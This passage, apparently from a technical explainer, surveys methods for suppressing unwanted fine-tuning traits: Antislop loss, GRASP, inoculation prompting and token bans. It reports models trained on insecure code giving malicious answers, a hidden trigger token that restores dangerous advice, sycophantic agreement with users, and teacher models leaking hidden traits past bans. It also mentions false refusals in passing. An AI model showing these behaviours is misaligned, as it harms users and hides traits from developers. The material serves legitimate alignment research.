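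DPO did much more harm, possibly through something like the squeezing effect described earlier. The limits in the Antislop loss also matter a lot. Effectively removing the switch-off in the first part cut the listed phrases by 98%, but writing quality fell from 67.8 to 19.6. Greatly strengthening the second part left quality at 69.7 but cut the phrases by only 56%.

Removing thousands of clichés did not make the writing more varied by this measure. A model can replace one predictable phrase with another, and the suppression rate would miss any replacement that isn't on the list. The study did not test openings such as "Certainly!", but the training method should be able to suppress them, because it can adjust the first token of an answer like any other.

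### Blocking an association without naming it

Sometimes a developer does not know what the model has wrongly learned. For example, fine-tuning a model to write insecure code can make it give malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. A developer could not have predicted this effect, called emergent misalignment, from a list of phrases.

Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, look for spurious correlations in how fine-tuning changes a model's parameters. They assume that an incidental feature shared by every example, such as a malicious persona, pushes the parameters in the same direction, while a varied task should spread its changes over many directions. If the original model also gives the shared feature a low probability, that feature's direction should dominate the overall change.

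Their method, GRASP, first fine-tunes the model normally with LoRA. For each matrix correction that LoRA learns, it finds the single direction that accounts for the most change, written as the product of two vectors, u and v. It then discards the fine-tuned model, starts again, and removes that direction from every gradient g:

$$g' = g - \langle g, uv^\top\rangle\, uv^\top$$

The term in angle brackets measures how much of the gradient lies in that direction. The method limits only what fine-tuning can add in that direction and leaves what the original model already had there unchanged.

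After ordinary fine-tuning on insecure code, a 32-billion-parameter model gave misaligned answers to 59.1% of general questions, or 4.0% when incoherent answers are excluded. With GRASP, both rates were 0%. The model still wrote insecure code, which was the intended task, 92.3% of the time, compared with 93.9% after ordinary fine-tuning.

In a second experiment with less artificial data, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on financial advice from Reddit, with 70% of the posts leaning politically right. The probability of a right-leaning answer on other political topics rose from 0.34 to 0.47 after ordinary fine-tuning, and to 0.40 with GRASP. Both methods made the model's financial advice worse. It scored 1.69 out of 5 before fine-tuning, 0.77 after ordinary fine-tuning and 0.99 with GRASP.

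The study did not include stock phrases. An opening shared by every answer might fit GRASP's assumptions well, since it would change the model in the same way each time. But the habit of answering a question instead of continuing it might fit them too, and developers want the model to learn that habit. GRASP finds a dominant direction of change but does not determine whether it is desirable. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues suggest that developers inspect the direction and use their knowledge of the task to decide whether to remove it.

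### Asking for the trait during training

With inoculation prompting, the developer keeps the examples that show an unwanted trait but adds an instruction that asks for it, such as "You give dangerous extreme sports advice." The model then shows the trait much less when it is used without the instruction.

The earlier gradient arithmetic suggests why this could work. Suppose a model opens with "Certainly" 2% of the time by default, but 90% of the time when told to. A demonstration that opens with "Certainly" contributes −0.98 to the gradient for that word's score without the instruction, but only −0.10 with it. With the instruction, the model already does what the example shows, so training should do little to change its default behaviour.

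The trait does not disappear, however. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) describes models trained on insecure code with a system prompt that called the assistant malicious and evil. They rarely gave misaligned answers by default, but the prompt "You are evil" easily brought the misalignment back. "You write insecure code" and even "You write secure code" also had some effect.

Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, report that Anthropic has used the technique in high-risk training for Claude Opus 4.6 and as a backup for Claude Mythos Preview. They also cite Riché and Warncke's objection that part of the benefit comes from training under a fixed prompt, whatever the prompt asks for. If so, the frozen-prompt problem would be useful here, since a model that ties a trait to one exact wording may not show it under another.

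Africa and Holmes tried to stop users from typing the instruction themselves. They added a new token to a model's vocabulary and trained it to stand for the unwanted trait, while keeping the rest of the model fixed. They then used this token, which no user can produce by typing, as the whole inoculation prompt and deleted it before deployment.

Africa and Holmes tested this on three models of 27 to 32 billion parameters, each fine-tuned on 5,000 examples. Averaged over the sports and finance tasks, models inoculated in English gave misaligned answers 17.9% of the time when prompted with the English instruction, compared with 1.8% for models inoculated with the token. Without any such instruction, the two methods kept dangerous advice out of ordinary answers about equally well. Restoring the token brought the trait back, so the method had hidden it rather than erased it.

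The token also weakened a desired trait in the OLMo model, the habit of adding historical background, which the model was supposed to learn from the same examples. It barely reduced sycophancy in Qwen, which agreed with users' wrong answers 29.8% of the time without inoculation, 27.4% with the token, and 17.7% with an English instruction. None of these experiments tested the technique on stock phrases, and a developer who used it against flattering openings could not assume that it would also reduce the model's tendency to agree with users.

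### A phrase that seemed to help

Removing a repeated phrase can also make a model worse. In *Accidental Attention Anchoring?*, a 2026 post on the Hugging Face forum, a practitioner describes accidentally inserting the same sentence between the request and the answer in every training example. The sentence, which Google's Gemini had written while preparing a script, promised an exact, technical and structured response based on a dataset about shrimp. After removing it and training again, the practitioner found that the new model followed the context and structure less closely.

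This is one anecdote, with no measurements, and the two training runs may have differed in other ways. One possible explanation is that the sentence told the model how to answer, so removing it took away an instruction as well as a repeated phrase. It is also unclear from the post whether the sentence counted toward the loss. If it did, the model learned to write the sentence before each answer and could then use it as a cue, much as "Okay" became a cue for solving mathematics problems.

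A fair test would compare the original data with one version that rewords the system prompt instruction in several ways and another that replaces it with a meaningless sentence. If the paraphrases worked as well as the original wording, the practitioner could remove the repetition and keep the benefit.

### When the behaviour outlasts the wording

Deleting "Great question!" from the demonstration data is enough if users merely dislike the phrase, but if the aim is to reduce flattery, the model may still flatter users in other words.

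Bans on particular tokens can fail in a similar way. In *A balloon effect*, Kim and Choi (2026) used a system prompt to give teacher models a trait, such as a love of snails, and asked them only to continue lists in formats such as three-digit numbers. A teacher with such a trait writes slightly different numbers from an ordinary model. Earlier research had shown that a student trained on these lists can acquire the preference, even though the lists never mention the animal.

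Kim and Choi looked for a character that the teacher used too often in a given position, such as 8 as the second digit, then banned it and had the teacher write new lists. They tested 16 traits in six formats on two small models, for 192 combinations. The teacher began with an overused character in 131 combinations, and in 102 of those 131, another character became overused after the ban. This did not happen in any of the 24 control runs with neutral system prompts.

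When Kim and Choi banned every digit, the snail teacher began to write "Snail". When they also banned the name, it wrote "snai", and when they banned the first three letters, it wrote fragments such as "snill" and "snoo". A ban on "wait" and related words had a similar effect on the reasoning model described earlier, which expressed its changes of direction in other ways.

By contrast, teachers that had acquired a trait through fine-tuning produced lists with no detectable excess of particular characters. The animal's name still appeared when the researchers banned all digits, but banning the first fragment of the name stopped the leak. Kim and Choi found that the system prompt had given the model a broad concept it could express in many ways, while their fine-tuning had mostly raised the probability of that one fragment.

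If SFT has mainly raised the probability of a simple stock opening such as "Certainly", lowering it again may be enough. False refusals are harder to fix because the model has to answer the request, as well as change its opening words. If "I'm sorry" is banned, the model could still refuse and start with "Unfortunately" instead.

Kim and Choi also trained students on filtered lists. Banning 14 overused features reduced the preference passed to the student to 26% of its original strength, although the difference in character frequencies between the two teachers' lists was still 81% of its original size. Selecting lists so that the two teachers' numbers had the same average first digit removed an obvious difference but did not detectably reduce what the students learned. In these experiments, how different the filtered lists looked was a poor predictor of what a model would learn from them.
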